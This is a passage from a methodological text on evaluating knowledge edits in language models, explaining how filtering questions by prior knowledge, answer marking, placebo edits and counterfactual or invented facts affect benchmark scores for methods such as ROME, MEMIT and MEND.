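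The evidence on whether a question's wording matters is mixed. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using one wording close to the source and one that was more conversational. None of their 104 comparisons showed a significant difference in how many questions a model got right. However, a model can get the same number right with each wording but answer different questions correctly, so these results don't show that one wording is enough for a filter, which judges each question separately. The direction of the question did affect how many were answered correctly. Among facts that GPT-5 could supply when given the original passage, it answered 83 per cent of questions that followed the order of the source, but 74 per cent of the reversed ones.

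Letting the model reason before it answers can have an even larger effect on whether a fact counts as known. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as known if the model usually answered all four versions of the question correctly (two wordings in each direction). By this standard, GPT-5 knew 62 per cent of the facts without reasoning and 84 per cent with it, although each question asked for a single fact and didn't require multi-step reasoning.

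Part of this benefit doesn't depend on what the reasoning contains. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Gemini-2.5-Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On 1,000 simple questions with many possible answers, the model answered 45.7 per cent correctly with reasoning switched off and 55.4 per cent with this filler. Suppose an evaluator excludes the questions the model answers correctly with reasoning switched off, then tests the edited model with the filler. Even if the edit has no effect, the model will correctly answer at least (55.4 − 45.7) / (100 − 45.7), or 18 per cent, of the remaining questions.

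*EtCon* (2025) evaluates the edited model with an instruction to reason step by step before answering. If such a test adds a filter to exclude facts the model already knew, the unedited model needs the same instruction. Using a reasoning model both times may not be enough, because *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that these models do not reason as well as they can about stored facts unless the prompt explicitly tells them to think step by step.

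### How a program misreads the answer

The program that marks the answers also makes mistakes. Pohl and colleagues checked 200 examples by hand, deliberately including many doubtful cases. In 150 of the 200, at least one edited model produced the expected answer only in the second half of a 64-token text. The raters judged whether the first answer in the text was correct.

Some verdicts were correct only by accident. One question asked for the main mineral in lithium batteries, and the model's reply began with "Lithium". The answer key had the word in lower case, so the case-sensitive search missed it and matched only a later mention of "lithium salts". If the program had stopped the model after the first sentence, it would have marked a correct answer wrong.

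The length of the model's text affects how often text search misses a correct answer and how often it finds a false match. The search missed few correct answers once the model had written at least ten tokens, but false matches increased when the text ran past about 30. If the unedited model is limited to a few words, it may stop at "Anna has one sibling, a brother" before naming Ben, and the exclusion filter will keep a question the model could have answered. If it writes a whole paragraph, it may mention a neighbour called Ben, and the filter will drop a valid question.

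A second language model can judge the answers instead, if it is accurate enough. On the same 200 examples, Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the raters 90 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 88 to 92 per cent for text search. Mistral-7B agreed only 63 to 76 per cent of the time.

Exact matching, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to the key, avoids false matches but rejects other forms of a correct name. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, estimated that exact matching recognised only 20 per cent of the correct answers to questions about someone's spouse and 35 per cent of those about a book's author. They seem to have counted each distinct answer once, however often the model gave it, so these figures give rare forms a lot of weight. The 2024 study of PaLM 2-S suggests a smaller problem for ordinary answers. Of 100 answers that exact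 matching had rejected, 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases of the correct answer, and 4 were either more specific or less specific than the key.

Strict marking has opposite effects on the two filters. When Park and colleagues kept only the zsRE questions that Llama 3 answered in exactly the right words, almost none were left. An exclusion filter with the same marking would have kept almost all the questions, as if the model knew almost nothing. Some of the rejected answers were also wrong in substance. In Park and colleagues' own example, a question about China United Airlines, the correct answer is given as "Beijing Nanyuan Airport", but Llama 3 replied with a full sentence that named a different airport, Beijing Capital.

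### Four levels of knowledge

The evaluator can estimate how often the model answers a question correctly instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. In their 2024 study, Gekhman and colleagues ran PaLM 2-S 170 times on each question, taking one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers for each of ten sets of demonstrations. They then sorted the questions into four levels.

| Level | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of questions |
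|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not considered | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Not considered | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% |

The filter for test questions should keep only Unknown ones, and the filter for linked facts should keep only HighlyKnown ones. The two middle levels, MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown, make up 40 per cent of the questions and are unsuitable for either purpose. A check with one greedy answer cannot identify them, because it counts every WeaklyKnown question as unknown and classifies MaybeKnown questions as known or unknown more or less by chance.

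Gekhman and colleagues tested their levels by fine-tuning the model on other facts and then asking the questions again. The model should still have failed the questions that were really Unknown, and it failed at least 96.8 per cent of those labelled Unknown. When they used fewer than ten sets of demonstrations to assign the levels, the model later answered more of the questions labelled Unknown correctly.

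They also tried showing the model the correct answer and measuring how likely the model was to call it true. This method was worse at identifying unknown facts. When they used it to label a similar share of questions as unknown, the fine-tuned model got many more of them right.

### Knowledge the model rarely states

Even a thousand answers can miss something the model has stored. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues measured knowledge by whether correct answers rank above incorrect ones. They collected 1,000 sampled answers to each of about 1,700 questions and added the correct answer if the model had not produced it. Their score for a question is

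K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

They ranked the answers in several ways, including by how likely the model was to write them. They also trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer was correct.

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The published example has two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking by probability ordered three of the eight pairs correctly, so K was 0.375. The classifier ordered all eight correctly, although the model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

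Across three models of seven to nine billion parameters, the greedy answer was correct for 21 per cent of the questions, and at least one of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct for 44 per cent. For 9 per cent of the questions, the model never produced a correct answer, but the classifier ranked the correct one above every incorrect one. The classifier's K was on average 40 per cent higher than the best score from the model's output probabilities, ranging from 14 per cent higher for Llama to 57 per cent higher for Gemma.

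Larger models also have facts that a direct question doesn't bring out. Calderon and colleagues gave GPT-5 the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appeared, and it could supply 95 per cent of the facts without reasoning. It could supply only 62 per cent when asked directly. The passage may have helped it guess some of the additional facts, but the researchers had selected facts that were hard to guess from the context.

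An exclusion filter removes only questions that the unedited model answers correctly, so it misses those where the model stores the fact but fails to produce it. An edit might make the stored fact easier to retrieve. If the edited model then answers correctly, the evaluator can conclude that the unedited model would not have given that answer, but not that it lacked the fact.

### What repeated checks remove

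Suppose an evaluator has 100 test questions. Each time it is asked, the unedited model has a 0.6 chance of correctly answering any of the first 50, and no chance of correctly answering any of the other 50. If the evaluator asks every question once and removes those the model answers correctly, about 70 will remain, including 20 from the first group. If the evaluator asks the unedited model these 70 again, the model will answer about 12 correctly (0.6 × 20), or 17 per cent.

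The exclusion filter therefore guarantees a no-edit baseline of zero only for the answers used for filtering. When the unedited model tries the remaining 20 questions again, it does better. This is regression to the mean. When people select cases for an extreme result, the next result tends to be less extreme, because luck contributed to the first one. Here, the 20 questions remained because the model happened to fail them once.

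Repeating the check, and dropping a question if any of the answers is correct, removes most of this effect.

| Independent checks | Questions left from the 0.6 group | All questions left | Share the unedited model would answer next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 70 | 17% |
| 2 | 8 | 58 | 8% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 53.2 | 3.6% |
| 4 | 1.3 | 51.3 | 1.5% |

In general, if p_i is the model's chance of answering question i correctly, then after n checks

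expected score on the next attempt = Σ p_i(1 − p_i)ⁿ / Σ (1 − p_i)ⁿ

The numerator is the expected number of correct answers the model would still give without the edit. The term p(1 − p)ⁿ is largest when p = 1/(n + 1), so whatever the individual chances are, the numerator is at most 25 per 100 original questions after one check and at most about 8 after four.

Four wrong answers to a single question are weak evidence about whether the model knows the fact, because a model with a 0.53 chance of answering correctly on each try would still fail all four about one time in twenty.

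The rule for combining the answers also matters. Calderon and colleagues take eight answers to each question and count the question as answered if more than half are correct. This is reasonable for deciding whether a model reliably knows something, but it would work badly as an exclusion filter. A model with a 0.6 chance of getting each answer right has a 41 per cent chance of getting no more than four out of eight right, so about 20 of the 50 questions would remain, as many as after a single check. Dropping a question after any correct answer would leave practically none of them.

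In the linked-fact check, by contrast, a lucky correct answer can lead the evaluator to keep a fact that the model does not state reliably. Suppose the model always knows 50 linked facts and has a 0.6 chance of stating each of 50 others. If the evaluator keeps every fact the model states in a single check, about 80 remain, and the model will fail to state about 12 of them (15 per cent) the next time. If the evaluator requires four correct answers out of four, about 56 remain, and the model will fail to state fewer than 5 per cent of them. An evaluator should therefore drop a test question after one correct answer, but keep a linked fact only after several.

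All these figures assume the checks are independent, meaning that the model's chance of answering a given question correctly is the same each time, whatever it answered before. This assumption fails completely if the evaluator repeats the same prompt with greedy decoding, because the model then gives the same answer every time. If 0.6 is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt gets the right answer, four checks with one prompt still leave 70 questions, and a new prompt will get 17 per cent of them right. Sampling only partly helps, because all the samples from one prompt share its wording and demonstrations.

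A marking error can also make the checks fail together. For example, if the answer key contains only "Ben" and the program rejects "Benjamin", a model that always answers "Benjamin" will fail every check. The evaluator should therefore vary the wording and the demonstrations, and add any missing aliases to the key. It also helps to ask the unedited model the remaining questions again with new prompts, and report that score as the baseline.

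### When the edit changes only the form of the answer

When asked who Anna's sibling is, an unedited model may answer "She grew up with her brother Benjamin". After fine-tuning on short statements, it may answer "Ben". Exact matching against "Ben" marks the first answer wrong and the second right, so the model appears to have learned the fact even though only the form of its answer changed.

Fine-tuning can also make old facts easier for a model to state, even if the training text doesn't mention them. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on questions that shared no subjects or answers with the test questions. Before training, the model answered none of the WeaklyKnown questions correctly under greedy decoding. Afterwards it answered between 6.5 and 17.2 per cent of them correctly, depending on the training set and the length of training.

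These results suggest roughly how large the effect could be in a test of an edit. An exclusion filter based only on greedy answers would keep the WeaklyKnown and Unknown questions, which make up 17 and 36 per cent of the total. After brief training on a representative mix of other facts, the model correctly answered 14.1 per cent of the WeaklyKnown questions and 1.8 per cent of the Unknown ones. The success rate on the remaining questions would then be (0.17 × 14.1 + 0.36 × 1.8) / 0.53, or about 6 per cent, even though the training text contained none of the tested facts. Evaluators can measure this effect with a placebo edit, which has the same form as the real edit but contains irrelevant information.

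Prompt edits can also affect the marking. Pohl and colleagues tested two prompt methods on GPT-J. The score for the method that retrieves only four facts rose more as the model wrote longer texts, but the hand-checked examples suggest that this was mostly due to false matches.

### The cost of filtering too strictly

A filter that drops a question after any correct answer will also drop questions the model only guessed. Suppose a question asks for a country, the correct answer is "United States", and the model gives that answer 2 per cent of the time whatever the subject. The chance of at least one correct guess is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8 per cent, over four independent checks, and about 97 per cent over 170. Removing such questions achieves little, because the unedited model would answer only 2 per cent of them correctly if asked again.

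Strict filters also leave fewer questions, which makes the scores less precise. If 1,000 test questions were split among the knowledge levels in the same proportions as PaLM 2-S's, an evaluator who kept only the Unknown ones would have 360. For a success rate near 50 per cent, the standard error would rise from 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points. Also requiring a HighlyKnown linked fact would leave about 86 questions (0.36 × 0.24 × 1,000) if the levels of the two facts were unrelated, and the standard error would be 5.4 points. The real number of questions would probably be lower, since a model that knows one fact about a family tends to know others. The loss should be smaller with counterfactual edits, because far more of the test questions would be Unknown.

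## How filtering changes the sample and the comparison of methods

A filter reduces the number of questions and changes what kinds of questions remain. Two models, or two editing methods applied to the same model, can therefore be tested on different questions, and a gap between their scores may come from the questions instead of the edits.

### Which questions survive

Cohen and colleagues report the share of RippleEdits questions they could use for each of five models, after checking whether the model knew the facts behind each question.

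| Model (parameters) | Recent facts | Random facts | Popular subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 29% | 33% | 71% |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 33% | 34% | 76% |
| LLaMA (7 billion) | 44% | 49% | 87% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 45% | 46% | 86% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 55% | 74% | 94% |

The filter mostly keeps more questions for larger models because they recall more linked facts. On recent facts, it kept 29 per cent of questions for GPT-2 XL and 55 per cent for GPT-3. If both figures refer to the same list, at most about half of GPT-3's questions (29/55) can also have been in GPT-2 XL's test. The two tests overlap much more on popular subjects, where the filter kept 71 per cent for GPT-2 XL and 94 per cent for GPT-3. At least 65 per cent of the list (0.71 + 0.94 − 1) was therefore kept for both models, which is more than two thirds of GPT-3's questions.

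Cohen and colleagues found that ROME's average score on the benchmark rises with model size, but they scored each model only on the questions left after filtering for that model. Some of the rise could come from differences between these sets of questions.

The table also shows that the filter favours well-known entities. For GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the share of cases that pass is more than twice as high for popular subjects as for random facts, presumably because the training data contains more about famous people. An exclusion filter has the opposite effect when the edited facts are true, since a model is more likely to answer questions about famous people correctly before the edit. Using both filters therefore favours cases where Anna is obscure but Maria and Ben are well known.

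The sibling question depends on a fact about Maria, the new object, so Anna's fame does not help the model answer it. In the popular subset, only the subjects are famous. Their Wikipedia pages average 7,376 views a day, compared with 68 for subjects in the random subset. The objects' pages average 1,177 views a day in the popular subset and 1,380 in the random subset. Cohen and colleagues draw each new object from other facts with the same relation, so choosing a famous subject does not make the new object famous.

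The popular subset's higher survival rate probably comes partly from its mix of questions. In that subset, 51 per cent of the questions use another name for the subject or ask about facts that should stay the same, compared with 29 per cent in the random subset. A model trained on a lot of text about the subject will pass the check for most of these questions.

### Whether well-known facts are easier to edit

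This preference for well-known entities distorts a score only if facts about them are easier or harder to edit. Pan, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Diagnosing Model Editing via Knowledge Spectrum* (2025) with about 2,000 questions from news quizzes. They classed subjects as famous or unfamous by monthly Wikipedia page views, then edited two Llama models. The table gives the share of successful edits.

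| Method | Llama-3.1 (8B): famous / unfamous | Llama-3.2 (3B): famous / unfamous |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.36 / 0.31 | 0.54 / 0.45 |
| MEMIT | 0.48 / 0.42 | 0.64 / 0.55 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.88 / 0.82 | 0.82 / 0.76 |

Edits about famous subjects succeeded 5 to 9 percentage points more often than edits about less famous ones. Pan and colleagues suggest that a model stores famous entities more distinctly, so an editing method can find the right place to change. This can explain at most part of the gap, because fine-tuning shows the same gap and doesn't search for a place to change.

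The paper also compares facts the model knew before the edit with facts it did not know, and finds that edits to known facts succeeded 4 to 7 points less often. This result is hard to interpret because the paper counts a fact as known if the model can already produce the target answer, which is the answer the edit is meant to install. A model that can already produce that answer needs no edit and should nearly always pass, yet the fine-tuned Llama-3.1 passed only 30 per cent of the time. The paper explains the result by saying that old beliefs are hard to overwrite, but this makes sense only if the edit replaces the known answer with a different one.

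Pan and colleagues scored the edited question and a paraphrase of it. RippleEdits suggests that fame can have the opposite effect on questions about the consequences of an edit. After ROME edits, GPT-J answered 53.8 per cent of the logical generalization questions in the random subset but only 5.5 per cent of those about popular subjects. With MEMIT, the scores were 53.0 and 7.0 per cent. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a famous entity has more related facts that would have to change. The most frequently edited relations also differ between the two subsets, so fame may explain only part of the gap.

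If a filter raised the share of famous subjects in a test from 50 to 80 per cent, AlphaEdit's score on direct questions for Llama-3.1 would rise only from 85 to 87 per cent. ROME's logical generalization score would fall from about 30 to 15 per cent if the whole gap in its scores were due to fame.

Changing the mix of questions does not necessarily change which method ranks first. On Llama-3.1, AlphaEdit beat MEMIT by 40 points on both famous and unfamous subjects, so the proportion of famous subjects does not affect their comparison as long as both methods get the same questions.

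### Lists filtered for another model

Zhong and colleagues filtered MQuAKE for GPT-J, but also used it to test GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-7B. Vicuna recalled every fact in only 62.4 per cent of the original chains.

The mismatch can make a model look worse at reasoning than it is. Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5 per cent of the multi-hop questions correctly and Vicuna 30.2 per cent. But Vicuna knew 62.4 per cent of the chains, and if all its correct answers came from those, it answered 48 per cent of them (30.2/62.4), which is higher than GPT-J's overall 40.5 per cent. The 48 per cent is an upper limit, since Vicuna may have answered some questions through shortcuts.

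A filter can stop working even for the model it was made for. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted MQuAKE cases by whether the unedited model got everything right, failed only the multi-hop question, or also failed at least one single fact. GPT-J failed at least one single fact in 1,627 of 2,877 cases (57 per cent), although the cases had been filtered to include only facts it could recall. The prompt probably explains much of this, since the original filter gave GPT-J eight worked examples before each question. An evaluator who changes the prompt or the marking has to run the filter again.

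In the same experiment, Llama-3-8B got a single fact wrong in only 920 of 3,428 cases (27 per cent), so it could evidently recall more of the list than GPT-J. But the list leaves out every fact that GPT-J could not recall, including any that Llama can, so Llama is tested mainly on easy facts.

Recent papers deal with the mismatch in different ways. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, from January 2026, avoids it by still using GPT-J, but this provides little evidence about how the methods work on newer models.

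Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, filtered the MQuAKE questions again, keeping only those on which the base model reasoned accurately. On the remaining questions, unedited GPT-J gave the original answer 98.4 per cent of the time and unedited Qwen3-8B 99.2 per cent. Their editing method, also called ACE, then beat the earlier method PMET by 9 points on GPT-J and 37 points on Qwen3-8B.

Each of those gaps is a fair comparison of two methods, because both were tested on the same questions and the same model. Comparing results between the two models is riskier. ROME scored 35.0 per cent on GPT-J and 28.8 per cent on Qwen3-8B. Yang, Fan and colleagues attribute the older methods' weaker results on Qwen3-8B to their fixed choice of layers, but differences in the questions used for each model could also contribute. The results table does not give the number of questions for each model.

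Filtering again can also narrow what a score measures. Park and colleagues point out that their filtered CounterFact scores measure edits to known facts, not insertions of new ones. A test filtered this way provides no evidence about how well a method inserts new facts, such as those about recent events.

### Counting only successful edits

The linked-fact check depends on the unedited model, so it leaves the same questions for every editing method applied to that model. RippleEdits also drops all questions about an edit that failed, and which edits fail depends on the method. A method that fails on difficult edits is then scored only on easy ones.

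Suppose a test has 50 easy edits and 50 hard ones, with one question about a consequence of each. Method A installs only the easy edits, and method B installs all of them.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Edits installed | 50 easy | 50 easy, 50 hard |
| Questions passed | 30 easy | 30 easy, 15 hard |
| Score on successful edits | 30/50 = 60% | 45/100 = 45% |
| Score on all edits | 30/100 = 30% | 45/100 = 45% |

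B does as well as A on the easy edits and also passes 15 questions about hard edits that A could not install. If the evaluator counts only successful edits, B scores 15 points lower than A, but only because its score includes these harder cases.

If a method never passes a question whose edit failed, the two scores are related as follows:

score on all edits = share of edits installed × score on successful edits

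For A this is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and for B it is 1 × 0.45 = 0.45. A reader who knows the share of edits installed can therefore correct for the selection.

Zhong and colleagues kept failed edits, but their results for Vicuna-7B show what would have happened if they had counted only the cases where the edited model could state every fact in the new chain. The figures in the last column are upper limits because they assume that all correct answers came from those cases.

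| Method | Cases where the model knew every fact | Multi-hop score, all cases | Multi-hop score, only those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 10.0% | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| MEND | 48.2% | 5.2% | 10.8% |
| ROME | 92.1% | 6.9% | 7.5% |
| MEMIT | 84.4% | 4.9% | 5.8% |

ROME ranks first when all cases are included, but MEND may rank first when only the selected cases are. Fine-tuning scores about a tenth as high as MEMIT over all cases, but nearly as high once filtering removes most of fine-tuning's failures.

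This makes some of the RippleEdits results hard to interpret. On GPT-2 XL, MEND averaged 39.1 per cent on logical generalization, ahead of MEMIT (29.0) and ROME (26.5), but Cohen and colleagues scored each method only on the edits it had made successfully. MEND may have led because its successful edits were easier, but that probably isn't the only reason, since it scored much lower than the others on both types of two-hop question, where easier edits should also have helped.

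The rule also led Cohen and colleagues to leave out results for prompt editing on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, because no more than 20 per cent of the edits in any subset were testable. The good average for prompt editing therefore comes only from the larger models.

Counting only successful edits is reasonable for measuring how well a model uses a fact it has learned, but it is a poor way to rank editing methods, because installing the fact is part of what a method has to do.

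Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, used a measure that takes account of weak edits without dropping them. They divide the increase in the log-probability of the consequence by the increase for the edited fact:

relative gain = Δ log P(consequence) / Δ log P(edited fact)

If an edit raises the log-probability of "Maria" by 4 and that of "Ben" by 1, the relative gain is 0.25. This measure also uses the unedited model as its baseline. But it is unstable when the edit barely changes the probability of "Maria", and "Ben" can become much more likely without becoming the model's answer.

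### Making scores comparable

An evaluator can compare models fairly by using only the questions that pass the filter for all of them. In their work on SOCRATES, Yang, Kassner and colleagues call it "misleading" to compare models on different subsets. They compare models of the same family only on questions where every model knows both facts and none seems to be guessing.

Scoring models on a shared set of questions can remove most of the test. GPT-4o answered 438 questions correctly, or 7.6 per cent, so about 5,800 questions were eligible when it was scored alone. In the comparison with GPT-4o mini, the larger model led by 118 questions, or 6.7 per cent, which implies that only about 1,800 questions were left. The weakest model largely determines which questions remain, so a shared set will also favour well-known facts even more. Adding another model later changes the set, so the evaluator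 has to recalculate all the scores.

A shared set of successful edits works less well for comparing methods. In the example with methods A and B, the shared set would contain only the 50 easy edits. Both methods would score 60 per cent, and B's success with the hard edits would not count. Scoring every method on all edits avoids this. *FisherEdit* (2026) does so with 1,000 records from the random subset of RippleEdits, testing the final model on every edit it was supposed to learn.

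An unfiltered score mixes failed edits with missing linked facts and answers the model already had, so it should at least appear next to a no-edit baseline. Reporting filtered and unfiltered scores together takes little extra work, since the evaluator can calculate both from the same answers if the edited model answers every question. It also helps to report how often the edit itself succeeded, as *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) does alongside its scores on the edit's consequences.

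Evaluators should also state how many questions remain for each model and method. Biran and colleagues do this for six models. Their set of correctly answered two-hop questions has 656 cases for Llama 3 70B but only 173 for Pythia 6.9B. For a rate near 50 per cent, the standard error is about 2 percentage points with 656 cases and almost 4 with 173. Cohen and colleagues give the number of remaining edits only as an average over three methods, such as 853 of 2,000 for GPT-2 XL on recent facts, so a reader cannot tell whether fewer edits remained for MEND than for ROME. Stating the numbers takes little effort and reveals a difference between samples, but it does not correct that difference.

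Matching on popularity can correct part of the difference between models' filtered question sets without requiring identical questions. The evaluator sorts the questions into bands by how well known the entities are, scores each band separately, and gives the bands the same weights for every model. For example, two models might both correctly answer 70 per cent of questions about famous people and 40 per cent of those about obscure people. If 80 per cent of one model's surviving questions are about famous people and the other model's are evenly split, the first scores 64 per cent overall and the second 55 per cent. Weighting the two bands equally gives both models a score of 55 per cent.

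Qin and colleagues took a simpler approach and mainly used the popular subset of RippleEdits, because models are more likely to recognise popular entities. But the new objects in that subset are not especially famous, so a model may lack the linked fact. For a question about Anna's sibling, the evaluator would have to match on how well known Maria is. Matching also requires enough questions in every popularity band, and small models may have very few left about obscure people. Even within a band, filtering keeps only the questions whose linked facts the model could recall.

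## Controls that do not depend on filtering

An evaluator can also control for prior knowledge without filtering out any questions, by changing the comparison, the fact being edited, or the follow-up questions.

### Comparing with the unedited model and with a placebo

An evaluator who keeps every question can report the no-edit baseline, as Pohl and colleagues do, and attribute only the difference from that baseline to the edit. *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?* (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also measures how the score changes when the added text is irrelevant.

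One test gives models a one-sentence definition of something new and checks what they can infer from it. For example, one definition describes *Dracula* as a horror serial on television, and the model has to complete "Dracula makes me feel" with options such as "scared", "athletic" and "brave". The test has 170 questions about TV shows, natural disasters and invented people, with an average of ten options each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the prompt includes the definition.

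| Model | No definition | Right definition | Random definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) | 34.1 | 60.0 | 27.7 |
| T5-Large (770 million) | 42.9 | 73.5 | 42.4 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 32.9 | 64.1 | 26.5 |

GPT-Neo scored 34.1 per cent without any definition, although random guessing would score only about 10 per cent. The rest of the sentence often favours one option, and a name like "Cyclone Niran" shows what kind of thing it refers to. For *Dracula*, the model has surely read about the vampire.

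The right definition raised GPT-Neo's score by 25.9 points, but it also made the prompt longer and put an encyclopedia-style sentence in front of the question. The random definition, which describes some other entity, does the same without supplying the relevant information. It is therefore a placebo edit. The effect of the information itself is

(real edit − no edit) − (placebo edit − no edit) = real edit − placebo edit

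For GPT-Neo, this is 60.0 − 27.7 = 32.3 points. The definition's content seems to have helped by more than the before–after difference, because irrelevant text lowered the score. But that drop is only 11 questions, so some of it may be chance.

In another test, Onoe and colleagues took sentences from Wikipedia, hid a phrase that also appears in the definition, and measured the model's perplexity on the hidden phrase. Perplexity is lower when the model gives the correct words a higher probability. The right definition lowered T5's perplexity from 14.3 to 13.6, but the placebo, a random definition, lowered it by the same amount. Without the placebo, the improvement would have seemed to come from the content of the right definition.

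Differences are harder to compare across models, because a model with a high baseline has less room to improve. With the right definition, GPT-2 XL gained slightly more than T5 (31.2 points against 30.6), but T5 made a larger share of its possible improvement (54 per cent, against 46 per cent for GPT-2 XL).

The study used random definitions only in prompts, but it also contains a kind of placebo for fine-tuning. After training a model on one entity's definition, the researchers asked it about similar entities. They did this to detect damage, but it also shows how a model answers a question after training on the wrong definition. GPT-Neo scored 57.7 per cent after training on the right definition and 18.3 per cent after training on another entity's. The 39-point gap probably overstates the value of the right information, since a definition of a similar entity can mislead the model. For example,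 training on a definition of one TV drama may make the model call another show a drama too.

A placebo should be irrelevant and closely resemble the real edit, but it should not point to a wrong answer. In 92 of the 170 questions, the correct answer appears in the right definition, so a model could do better just by choosing a word from the definition. A random definition usually lacks the correct answer, so using one as the placebo cannot detect this.

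In the running example, "Clara's mother is Elena" would be a loose placebo. "Anna's dentist is Maria" is stricter, because it names the same two people as the real edit but doesn't make Ben Anna's sibling. If the model answers "Ben" as often after this placebo as after the real edit, it is responding to the names and not to the word "mother".

### False facts

With a counterfactual edit, the no-edit baseline for the direct question is close to zero, so the score after the edit needs almost no correction.

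Questions about consequences don't have the same protection, because the old and new facts can lead to the same answer. In MQuAKE's answer key, the old and new answers always differ, but MQuAKE draws its false objects at random from those that occur with the relation, so some new answers may be easy to guess. An evaluator could instead choose false objects that are hard to guess and that change the answer. For example, one CounterFact edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, which is a common guess and uses the same alphabet. A model would be unlikely to guess Georgian, which also has a different alphabet.

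False facts also have a drawback, because they can conflict with other facts the model has learned. In the MQuAKE example, James Watt becomes the creator of *WALL-E*, a film that came out almost two centuries after he died. If the edit fails because of this conflict, the failure may be weak evidence of how well the method would install a true fact.

Results with false facts may not carry over to real ones. Zhong and colleagues tested GPT-J on both, prompting it to reason step by step. The table gives the percentage of multi-hop questions it answered correctly after editing.

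| Method | False facts | Real updates |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MEND | 11.7 | 38.2 |
| ROME | 19.9 | 11.3 |
| MEMIT | 11.8 | 4.8 |

ROME performed best on false facts, but MEND performed best by far on real updates. Besides being true, the real updates cover only six relations, mostly political offices and similar positions, and Zhong and colleagues suspect that MEND is especially good at editing some of these relations. Even so, false facts alone are not enough to test how a method handles real updates.

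### Invented people and places

If Anna is a made-up person, the model cannot have read about her mother or siblings, and the edit has no earlier belief about her to override. But the model can still guess, and an edit can make its guesses more accurate.

Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Writability and the Pathway*, measured this with 100 invented facts, such as "Altherion was founded in the year 1380". They added new memory tables to GPT-2, a small older model, and trained these on 50 of the facts without changing the original weights. They kept the other 50, which were about different invented subjects, out of training as controls. In one version, they changed only the table entries that the training sentences used. In another, they also changed the shared weights that read the tables. The figures are averages over three runs.

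| Percentage of 50 facts | Table entries only | Entries and shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained facts, completed correctly in the training wording | 100 | 100 |
| Untrained facts, completed correctly in the same wording | 29.3 | 18.7 |
| Untrained facts, completed with an answer from another trained fact | 68.7 | 81.3 |
| Trained facts, correct answer mentioned when asked as a question | 5.3 | 28.7 |
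| Untrained facts, correct answer mentioned when asked as a question | 2.0 | 7.3 |

Before training, the model scored zero in every row. Afterwards, it correctly completed up to 29 per cent of the facts it had not been taught. The no-edit baseline would not have revealed these correct guesses, because training caused them.

The facts share many answers, which makes guessing easy. For 35 of the 50 untrained facts, the correct answer also belongs to a trained fact. Gao and colleagues calculated the score for a strategy that ignores the subject and always gives the most common trained answer for the relation. This strategy would get 26 per cent of the untrained facts right, close to the model's score on them, and 38 per cent of the trained ones.

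The 28.7 per cent in the fourth row is therefore weak evidence that the model connected each answer with its subject. Subtracting the 7.3 per cent for untrained facts leaves 21.4 points, but the trained and untrained facts aren't equally easy to guess. Thirteen trained facts have answers that no untrained fact shares. The version with changed shared weights mentioned the correct answer for four of these, and the other version for none. This is better evidence of a connection, although some of these answers belong to several trained facts.

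An evaluator can avoid most of this problem by giving every invented fact its own answer or giving both sets the same mix of answers. Randomly assigning subjects to the two sets also prevents one set from having more revealing names.

Gao and colleagues also checked the marking by giving the original GPT-2 the correct fact in its prompt and then asking the question. It mentioned the right answer in 49 of 50 cases, but only two answers matched the key exactly. When the key had "1380", for example, the model wrote "In 1380." The trained models scored zero by exact match on the question versions of the facts, but this check shows that even a model given the fact in its prompt would nearly always fail by that measure.

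Inventing the subject also leaves an evaluator few consequences to ask about. The founding year is the only fact about Altherion in the model, so a question can only combine it with general knowledge, for instance by asking in which century Altherion was founded. There are also no older facts about Altherion that an edit could damage.

An edit that links an invented subject to a real object keeps some of its consequences. If Anna is invented but Maria is a real person whose son the model can name, the edit still leads to Ben. Onoe and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL so that the unknown Lawrence Palmer runs Apple, and the model wrote that he was famous for designing the Macintosh. When the company was also unfamiliar ("State Powers"), the model wrote that Palmer was famous for a role in a television series. These are single examples, but they suggest that a model can use an edit more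 easily when it knows something about the subject or the object.

This design works only when the edited fact comes first in the chain. To ask for the mother of Tom's wife, the evaluator would also have to teach the model that Tom is married to Anna. The question would then test whether the model can combine two new facts, which is a different skill from combining a new fact with an old one.

### Facts from after the training data

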